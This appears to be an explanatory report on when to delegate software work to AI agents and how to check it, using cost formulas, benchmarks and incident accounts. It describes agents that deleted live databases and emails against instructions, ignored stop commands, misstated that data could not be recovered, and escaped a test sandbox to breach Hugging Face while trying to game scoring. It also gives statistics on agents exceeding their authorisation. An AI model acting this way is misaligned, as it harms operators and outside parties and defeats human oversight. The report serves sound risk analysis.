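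False alarms did little damage here, unlike in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments. When the software rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the code working. This study used newer models and sent the message after the agent had finished rather than during its first steps, and either difference could explain the result. Based on both studies, it seems safer to let a run finish and then check the result than to interrupt it on a weak suspicion.

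### Matching the action to the cause

Once a check shows that a run failed, the firm can choose among the remedies Shi and Assunção proposed: giving a hard task to a person, replacing a weak model with a stronger one, or trying again after a bad run.

One failure strongly suggests that an issue is hard. In an example where half the issues are easy (90% success per attempt) and half are hard (10%), a new issue has a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. If that attempt fails, the issue is probably hard, and the second attempt has only an 18% chance. After two failures, the chance is 11%. If every issue instead had a 50% chance on every attempt, earlier failures would not change the chance of success.

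Many tasks are still too hard for even the leading models. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, all nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, failed the same 38 of the 69 tasks. Paying for more attempts at such tasks is a poor use of money. Before handing one to a programmer, the firm should check that the request contained what the agent needed and that the success test is sound, because a missing fact or a broken test also makes every model fail.

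A weak model, by contrast, fails on many kinds of work that another model completes, and repeated attempts don't close the gap. In *sudo L7*, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52% of attempts and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, passed 32%, so replacing the model can help far more than adjusting how the firm uses it. But a better model helps less with tasks that the old one almost always failed. In Ge and colleagues' formula, one extra point of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 2% chance to only about 5%, so the new model will still fail most tasks that were far beyond the old one.

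When an agent fails at a task it has solved before, or at a very similar one, the likely cause is a bad run. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10% of its attempts at the *Multi-step SWE* tasks but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of expert-written tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus on only 9. A firm that can reliably check patches could retry Opus until one passes, while a firm that has to accept the first patch would be better off with Astra.

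A retry should start from clean code or give the agent new information. Cuadron and Gupta found that restarting an agent on its own broken code, without telling it anything was wrong, did not help. If the billing patch fails, the firm can restore the old code and run the agent again, or keep the patch and tell the agent that a customer who clicked twice was still charged twice.

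## Failures that cost far more than a wrong answer

Restoring the old code undoes a bad billing patch, but it doesn't reverse a refund to the wrong customer or bring back a deleted database. Each of these counts as one failed run in a success rate, and the damage may not count at all if the agent also fixed the bug.

The firm's expected loss per run adds up every kind of failure:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

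Here pᵢ is the chance of failure i in a run and sᵢ is its severity in dollars. In the earlier example, an agent's bad patches cost the firm an average of $10 per run. Suppose the same agent also deletes the live customer records in 1 run in 2,000, at a cost of $200,000 each time. Deletions add an average of $100 per run, bringing the total to $110. A model that makes half as many bad patches would lower the total only to $105. A recent backup that reduced the cost of a deletion to $2,000 would lower the total to $11.

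At this rate, a trial of 100 runs has a 95% chance of including no deletions. The firm would need about 6,000 runs in a row without a deletion, all under the same conditions, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. The average can also mislead a small firm. If it has only $150,000, the first deletion bankrupts it, so there are no later runs to spread the cost over.

### What a success test misses

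Suppose an agent is fixing a bug that makes a program charge customers twice. If the program still does so after the patch, the task has failed. If the patch works but the agent switched off a security check or read customers' card details to test it, the agent has completed the task by unacceptable means. The agent might also delete old invoices while looking for the bug, which is damage outside the task whether or not it fixes the bug. Tests of the billing code would catch the faulty patch but probably not the other two problems.

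*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark that checks only the finished patch also can't detect when an agent completes the task but oversteps its scope. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of such oversteps, reports that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Agents often still appeared to complete their tasks.

### Replit's deleted database

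In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was building a program with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the project's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that it should change nothing.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the company's agent had deleted live data, and he called this unacceptable. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes the claim that the agent also fabricated data to hide its mistake, but Masad's post doesn't confirm it.

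The OECD's AI-generated summary also wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. The agent had told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

The freeze changed the agent's instructions but not its access. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating the development and live databases, the safeguard that had been missing.

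### A test inbox and a real one

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an agent in the OpenClaw harness to sort a small test inbox, and it worked well for weeks. In February 2026 she also gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

Yue's screenshots, which the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog, show that she told the agent three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She had to shut it down on the computer running it.

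The extent of the damage is less clear. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to delete emails.

Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run gets too long, the harness condenses the earlier part. Yue says her instruction was lost in this process. Her explanation fits the events but may not be the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

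If Yue is right about compaction, her weeks of success couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. Testing longer on the same inbox would have made her more confident without showing how the agent would handle her real inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she later called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

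Her requirement for approval existed only as text that the agent had to remember. An email account that blocked deletions without her confirmation would have protected her even after the agent lost the instruction. Her only way to stop the agent remotely was to send it a message and rely on it to obey.

### PocketOS and the misplaced token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness deleted PocketOS's live database with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted it. The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

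According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete live data. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too.

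Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token and that the deletion took effect immediately. Users had 48 hours to undo the same action on Railway's website, but commands sent by software had no such grace period. The account of the staging job comes only from Crane.

Crane's post also reproduces what he calls the agent's written confession, which lists the safety rules the agent broke and includes a statement that it guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The agent wrote it afterwards because Crane had asked for an explanation, and a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it's true. Tom's Hardware reports a similar explanation from Replit's agent, that it "panicked instead of thinking".

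Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild the records from payments and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware, so the lasting harm was much smaller than the post suggests.

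The token had been in that file without causing any trouble until an agent ran into an obstacle and searched for a way around it. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a delay or a separate backup would have made it easy to reverse. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes that Crane put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision.

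### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around those controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some that joined had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Other agents refused to take part.

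Many of the agents had an impossible task because the weakness they were told to exploit didn't allow an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

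OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary reason for the agents' behavior, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Both explanations involve agents trying to pass the test by cheating.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound, but during training in May, agents had left messages for one another and reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed.

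These tests had neither the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers nor its monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the earlier version would have worked.

OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. If so, the behaviour depends heavily on the setting as well as the model. METR hasn't verified this result, because checking OpenAI's report was outside its remit. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could also remove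 non-public information from METR's report.

The agents obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. An agent's failure can therefore harm people other than its operator, and a firm that counts only its own losses will underestimate the severity.

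### How often agents exceed their authority

Four incidents can show how severe failures happen, but not how often. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority.

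In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right fix but also published sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. The run counted as both a completion and a violation.

Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task, so completion was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its authority. The rate across configurations ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

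Agents were not clearly more careful when more was at stake. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action directly harmed safety or privacy. Agents took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs when it did and 20.8% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Violations were more common under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than with malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%).

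Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The experiment doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, because agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also always answered and always refused forbidden actions, which a busy person might not do.

The 19.2% figure comes from tasks based on cases in which an agent had already overstepped. The researchers added pressure to overstep and left the forbidden action technically possible, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. If one everyday task in twenty resembled these, and agents never overstepped on the others, the everyday rate would be about 1%, but nobody knows the real proportion. The figure could also be too low in some respects, since the researchers counted only the violations they had listed in advance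 and gave each run just five minutes.

*SNARE* (2026), another benchmark, found nearly the same rate, with coding agents taking unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios were also designed to elicit this behaviour, so the agreement between the two benchmarks doesn't make one in five a better estimate for ordinary use.

The rate can also vary widely with the prompt. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment of about 7,500 runs in which Claude Code took unrequested actions 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't state what it was authorised to do, and never when the prompt did.

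### What users notice and report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in real use by collecting 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. These posts contained 6,623 reported failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types.

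Posts reporting failures made up 2.7% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs these users made. One post might follow a thousand uneventful runs, and many failures never lead to a post. People are also more likely to write about something unusual or infuriating. The researchers excluded cases where an agent simply lacked the ability to do the task, such as failing to fix a bug, and their software missed about a third of the failures that human reviewers identified.

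The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios about five types of failure and said whether they had experienced them, which gave 14 to 17 answers per type. How often people reported a type on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it, as these examples show.

| Type of failure | Share of the Reddit reports | Participants who had experienced it |
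|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Overconfidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Bypassing security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

The survey doesn't give a rate per run, because a participant who had seen a failure once in two years counted the same as one who saw it every day. The proportions are also imprecise because each type got so few answers.

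Participants rated bypassed security controls and exposed information as the most serious failures. Across the 23 types of failure, they expected the more serious ones to be harder to notice. This pattern may be partly imagined, because people who had never experienced a failure tended to rate it as more serious and less noticeable. But if the most serious failures are hard to notice, some participants may have had their information exposed without knowing it, in which case the figure of 1 in 14 is too low.

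Lists of incidents have the same limitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. These cases show that such failures recur, but not how often an operator should expect one.

### Conditions that an operator can see in advance

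Because severe failures are rare, it is hard to predict which runs will cause them, even with a good monitor. Suppose 1 run in 2,000 would cause severe harm, and a monitor catches 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In 20,000 runs, it would catch nine of the ten harmful ones but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

It is easier to tell whether an agent could do severe harm than to predict when or why it will go wrong. An operator can check what the agent can change or delete, which passwords and tokens it can find, and whether anyone could restore what it destroys. Such a check could have shown in advance that Replit's agent could write to the live database and that Yue's could delete real email.

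For this check, an operator has to look beyond the permissions it meant to give. PocketOS had intended its token only for managing web addresses, and Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume would delete its backups. To see the danger, a firm would have had to test what the token could do and read the documentation on backups.

The operator can't tell from these conditions how likely a disaster is, because many agents presumably have write access to valuable data and never destroy it. At Hugging Face, the conditions were also harder to see, because OpenAI's agents got out through software weaknesses that nobody had known about. A list of known permissions is therefore less reassuring when the agent is good at finding new ways to gain access.

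For the billing bug, the firm can still compare the worst plausible results of two levels of access. An agent working on a copy of the code with invented customers could waste a day's work, but one with access to the live payment system could charge every customer again.

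## Deciding what to delegate and what to check

Limiting an agent's access doesn't settle which jobs to give it. For each job, the firm's programmer can do the work by hand, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. The cheapest choice depends on four costs, here in minutes of staff time, and two probabilities:

- H is the cost of doing the job by hand.
- a is the cost of instructing and running the agent.
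- c is the cost of checking the result.
- L is the loss from a failure that nobody catches, including any later repair.
- p is the agent's success rate at this kind of job.
- d is the chance that a check catches a failure.

The expected cost of unchecked delegation is

a + (1 − p)L

and the expected cost of checked delegation is

a + c + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

If the check catches a failure, the programmer does the job by hand after all, at a cost of H. If it misses one, the firm bears the loss L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

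c < (1 − p) × d × (L − H)

The right-hand side is the chance of catching a failure multiplied by the saving from catching it. The cost of running the agent doesn't appear, so making the agent cheaper to run doesn't change whether its work is worth checking.

Suppose a job takes 120 minutes by hand, 10 to delegate and 20 to check, and a check catches 80% of failures. The table shows the expected time for each choice in minutes.

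| Success rate | Loss from a missed failure | By hand | Unchecked | Checked | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 120 | 40 | 45.6 | Delegate unchecked |
| 50% | 300 | 120 | 160 | 108 | Delegate and check |
| 90% | 3,000 | 120 | 310 | 99.6 | Delegate and check |
| 50% | 3,000 | 120 | 1,510 | 378 | Do it by hand |

One agent could face all four jobs in the same week, and it deserves a different level of trust in each. Of the two that call for a check, the firm checks the one with a 300-minute loss because the agent often fails, and the one with a 3,000-minute loss because even a rare failure loses a lot of time.

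With a loss of 300 minutes, doing the job by hand takes the least expected time if the success rate is below 42%, and delegating without checking takes the least if it is above 86%. With a loss of 3,000 minutes, those thresholds rise to 87% and 99.1%.

The firm can also improve the check or reduce the loss. At a 50% success rate and a loss of 3,000 minutes, delegation would become the better choice if a 20-minute check caught at least 98% of failures. It would also become the better choice if the firm cut the loss below 420 minutes, perhaps by releasing the patch to a few customers first.

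### When people and checks make mistakes

The formulas assume that the programmer's own work never fails and that a check never rejects good work. If a fraction f of the programmer's jobs fail unnoticed, the expected time for doing a job by hand, including losses, is H + fL. For the job with a 50% success rate and a loss of 3,000 minutes, checked delegation takes less expected time than working by hand once the programmer fails more than about one time in seven.

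False alarms make checking less attractive. If a check rejects a share g of good results and the programmer redoes them all, checked delegation takes an extra pgH minutes. For the job with a 90% success rate and a loss of 3,000 minutes, a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the total from 99.6 to 121.2 minutes, slightly more than doing the job by hand. The strict AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test rejected far more than 20% of good code.

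Simpler rules leave out the time it takes to redo the work. If a check takes c minutes and a missed fault loses L minutes, the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces back to the 1970s, calls for a check whenever the chance of a fault exceeds c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for errors that remain after review, but still assumes that corrections take no time. That assumption is reasonable for a misread number on an invoice, but it leads to too much checking on a two-hour programming job. With a 20-minute check and a loss of 300 minutes, the standard rule calls for a check when the chance of failure is above 6.7%. Including the time to redo the job and the failures that the check misses raises that threshold to 13.9%.

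### What checking costs

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a version of the checked-delegation formula in which reviewers catch every failure. An expert reviews the model's draft and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the figures for a subset of these tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The speed-up is therefore

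404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

so the expert saves only about 11% of the time.

*Counting the Bandages* points out that this result depends on the assumption that experts redo rejected drafts from scratch. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56. GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones presumably produce more acceptable drafts. But even an instant, perfect model couldn't raise the speed-up above about 3.7 while each review takes 109 minutes.

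*GDPval* also considers asking the model for new drafts until one is good enough, which raises the speed-up to 1.39. Retrying works if each attempt has the same chance of success. For the billing firm's job, with a 50% success rate and a loss of 300 minutes, retrying until a result passes the check would take 100 minutes on average, compared with 108 for trying once and then doing the work by hand. But if the agent always succeeds at half of these jobs and always fails at the rest, retrying takes 240 minutes on average, because on the jobs it can't do, the agent keeps producing bad patches until the check misses one.

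An extra check may not save time if a later one would catch the same faults. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) measured the effect of adding an AI reviewer before automatic tests. The reviewer added 5.6 seconds for each good patch and saved 8.8 seconds for each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if at least 39% of patches were faulty. The experimenters had planted the faults, and the threshold would change with slower tests or other kinds of fault.

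*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which people can fail at their own work and extra checking effort helps less and less. Its example is a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases both alone and with an AI system's findings. A reading was correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all 14 conditions. The clinician was correct in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's findings. The AI alone was correct in 36.8%.

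According to Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, checking the AI took the clinician 62% as long as reading a case alone and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. Checking would therefore be worthwhile only if avoiding a missed error was worth at least about 26 times the effort of reading a case. The 9% is extremely rough, because the clinician with the AI got just one more case right than the AI did alone. The researchers use the example to show how to set their model's values from data, not to test the model.

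### Who pays for the check

The person who checks the work often bears only part of the loss from a missed failure. Suppose a failure loses the firm 3,000 minutes but the programmer only 300. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the programmer has a reason to check its work, and the job uses about 169 minutes of the firm's time on average. If the firm switches to an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the programmer stops checking, because it would now take more of their time than it saves on average. The firm's average then rises to 310 minutes, even though the new agent is more reliable.

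Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi find that a more capable AI system can lower the value of the work an institution receives, even when every worker acts rationally. One remedy they analyse is to reward checking directly, if the institution can observe it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes shallow review as rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

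Reviewers also check less when they are busy. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on a review delays the work waiting behind it, so reviewers let more drafts through unchecked as the backlog grows. Suppose a backlog doubles the value of staff time but leaves the loss from a failure at 300 minutes. For the job with a 50% success rate, the total is now 170 for unchecked delegation, 186 for checked delegation and 240 for work by hand, so the firm would stop checking even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

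*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In the formulas above, a cheaper agent doesn't directly make checks less worthwhile, but it could do so indirectly by producing more work than reviewers can get through.

### Trust as a threshold

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader framework in which both people and AI agents can delegate work or accept it. The framework also covers the transfer of authority and responsibility. The paper lists 11 characteristics of a task, several of which match terms in the formulas. Criticality and reversibility affect the loss L, while verifiability affects the cost of a check and its chance of catching a failure.

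They distinguish reputation, which is an agent's verifiable record, from trust, which they describe as a threshold the delegator sets for a particular context. An agent with a good reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. At the billing firm, a 90% success rate is above the 86% needed to leave work unchecked when a failure wastes 300 minutes, but below the 99.1% needed when it wastes 3,000.

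Some tasks are too small to be worth delegating. If instructing and running the agent takes 10 minutes, it isn't worth giving it a job you could do yourself in 8, even if it always succeeds. Tomašev and colleagues call this limit a "complexity floor".

For work that is hard to verify, they recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means splitting a task until someone can check each part. The firm could first ask the agent for a test that reproduces the double charge, which a programmer can check in minutes, and only then ask for the repair. This seems useful for the 50% job with the large loss, where delegation fails mainly because the check misses too much. However, the formulas don't include the effort of dividing the work and making sure that parts which pass separately also work together.

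Other considerations don't fit into a calculation for a single job. Lubars and Tan's account of delegation, which *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises, includes a person's motivation alongside difficulty, risk and trust. A programmer may want to do a job because it is interesting or good practice. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who delegate routine work may lose the ability to judge it, and suggest sometimes giving them tasks that an agent could have done. Lost skill would eventually raise H and lower d, but a firm that does the calculation one job at a time won't account for this.

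### Estimating the success rate

The success rate is usually the hardest number to find. Agents' own confidence is a poor source, and a benchmark's rate comes from other people's repositories, which can differ a great deal from the firm's. The firm can combine the benchmark with its own trials by treating the benchmark as a small number of earlier trials:

estimated p = (m × b + s) / (m + n)

Here b is the benchmark success rate, m is the number of trials it counts for, and s is the number of successes in n local trials.

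Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark, and the firm counts this as ten trials, with 7 successes and 3 failures. The agent then succeeds at 8 of 20 local jobs, so its estimated success rate is (7 + 8) / (10 + 20), or 50%. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% interval from roughly 33% to 67%.

Counting the benchmark as ten trials is a judgement, and a firm whose code is unlike the benchmark's should count it as fewer. In this example, the estimate would be 43% if the benchmark counted as 2 trials and 60% if it counted as 40. Across this range, checked delegation is better when a missed failure loses 300 minutes, and work by hand is better when it loses 3,000.

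In these examples, overestimating the agent wastes more time than underestimating it. If the firm believes the success rate is 90% when it is really 50%, it wastes an extra 52 minutes per job with the smaller loss and 258 with the larger. If it believes the rate is 50% when it is really 90%, it wastes about 6 and 20 minutes. A firm with little evidence should therefore lean towards a low estimate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also find that overestimating an AI system leads people to delegate too much, while underestimating it leads them to do more by hand and reduces both gains and losses.

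The trial jobs should resemble the work to come, because the average success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard jobs. If the 8 successes were 7 of 10 easy jobs and 1 of 10 hard ones, a programmer who can recognise hard jobs in advance should estimate a 70% success rate for easy jobs and 10% for hard ones, before adding any benchmark evidence.

### What clean trials leave open

A few dozen trials can give a useful estimate of ordinary failures but not of rare disasters. If a disaster happens in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this chance is still 5% when r is 2.95%, so 100 runs without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. For n such runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

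A 3% chance of a disaster that wastes 100,000 minutes adds an expected loss of 3,000 minutes to every run, while delegating a two-hour job saves at most 110 minutes. Limiting the agent's access or keeping a tested backup reduces that expected loss with far less effort than running thousands more trials.

A supplier's claim of a 0% failure rate is hard to use without the number of trials. Zero failures in 10 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of 26%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures.

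How much a record of failed attempts shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Testers start the agent at each stage and record whether it gets through. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the testers want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that limit for 169 further attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

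An agent keeps its progress in this sense if, for example, it saves a password in its notes during one run and finds it in the next. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to get through a stage in real use than in the test, and the test doesn't measure whether this is true.

Trials also can't show the firm every way an agent might fail. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure testers haven't seen before. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 100 sessions produced 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 12%.

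Li and colleagues' method puts an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often testers check it. With an ordinary limit, a tester who keeps checking and stops as soon as the results seem good will be overconfident. The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of finding a new kind started at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%.

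Fewer, broader categories would have made new kinds of failure rarer, and a language model did the labelling. Most of the unseen failures may also be minor. The method counts trivial and catastrophic new failures equally, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage.

### When an estimate expires

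A change to the model, harness, prompt, codebase or permissions can make the firm's estimates outdated. For example, new permissions may leave the success rate at 90% but raise the time lost per failure from 300 minutes to 3,000, which increases the expected time for unchecked delegation from 40 minutes to 310.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an operator can learn about a changed agent from its old logs. The logs are a reliable guide only if nothing else has changed and the agent doesn't react to learning of the change. An operator may not know that something else has changed, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Repeating a few standard jobs every month would be an easy way to notice such a replacement.

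A firm's old logs are more useful for predicting the effects of some changes than others. Suppose the firm adds a gate, a rule that blocks commands a monitoring program scores as risky. If the gate ends the run, the firm can check its logs to see which runs would have ended early. It also needs to know when any harm occurred, since the gate can't prevent harm that came before the block. If the gate lets the agent try something else, the old logs don't show what the agent would have done next.

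Zhao and colleagues tested two gates of this second kind in an isolated computing environment. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either one. They then restored saved copies of the environment and repeated only the runs each gate would have blocked. This led to the same decisions as a full live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

After a model update, a firm without saved copies can still give its old record less weight instead of discarding it. It might count its 50% estimate as ten trials instead of thirty. If the new model then succeeds at 8 of 10 jobs, the estimate becomes (5 + 8) / 20, or 65%. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's permissions expire automatically if its record does not remain good, and end at once if the record suddenly worsens or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

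### Whether the estimates are worth making

All this may take more time than it saves. Twenty trials at 30 minutes each, for delegation and checking, take 600 minutes. For the job with a 50% success rate and a loss of 300 minutes, checked delegation saves only 12 minutes over doing it by hand, so the firm would need 50 such jobs to make up that time. By then it might have changed the model. The trials add less work if they are real jobs that the firm needed done anyway, but a programmer with one unusual bug still can't run twenty of them first.

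I think the objection is right about individual jobs, but an operator doesn't need a separate estimate for each one. The thresholds between choices are far apart, so it is usually enough to know whether the agent succeeds nearly always or only sometimes, and whether a missed failure would do a little harm or a lot. The operator can sort its work into a few classes and pool the results within each.

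| Class of work | Example | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, agent nearly always succeeds | Labels in an internal report | Delegate without a check |
| Small loss, mixed record | Bug in an internal tool | Delegate and check |
| Large loss, agent nearly always succeeds | Layout of customers' invoices | Delegate and check |
| Large loss, mixed record | Repair of the double charge | Do it by hand, or delegate parts that are easy to check |
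| Possible disaster | Commands on the live payment system | Give no access, whatever the record |

Published proposals group tasks in similar ways. Tomašev and colleagues suggest delegating routine tasks with little overhead and critical ones with stronger assurance. For some classes, such as financial transactions, nobody could skip the checks to save time. *The Checking Problem* (2026) groups work by how much effort checking takes compared with doing. Fields extracted from a document are easy to check, so a tool can be worth using even if someone reviews everything, while judgement-heavy work can take nearly as long to check as to do.

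The firm can also choose to review only a sample of the work in a class. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, so the harm per action grows as people review less. With its illustrative numbers, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when the harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, 8% when it is four-fifths, and zero when it is greater. Reviewing a sample also lets the firm keep track of the agent's success rate on work it would otherwise accept unseen.

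A class of jobs is worth splitting when its failures keep coming from the same kind of job. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of half the jobs in a class and 10% of the other half, and a missed failure loses the firm 300 minutes. If the firm assumes every job has a 50% chance of success and checks every result, each job takes 108 minutes on average. If a programmer can tell the two kinds apart beforehand, the firm can delegate the easy ones unchecked and do the hard ones by hand, which lowers the average to 80 minutes.

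## Supervising a delegated run

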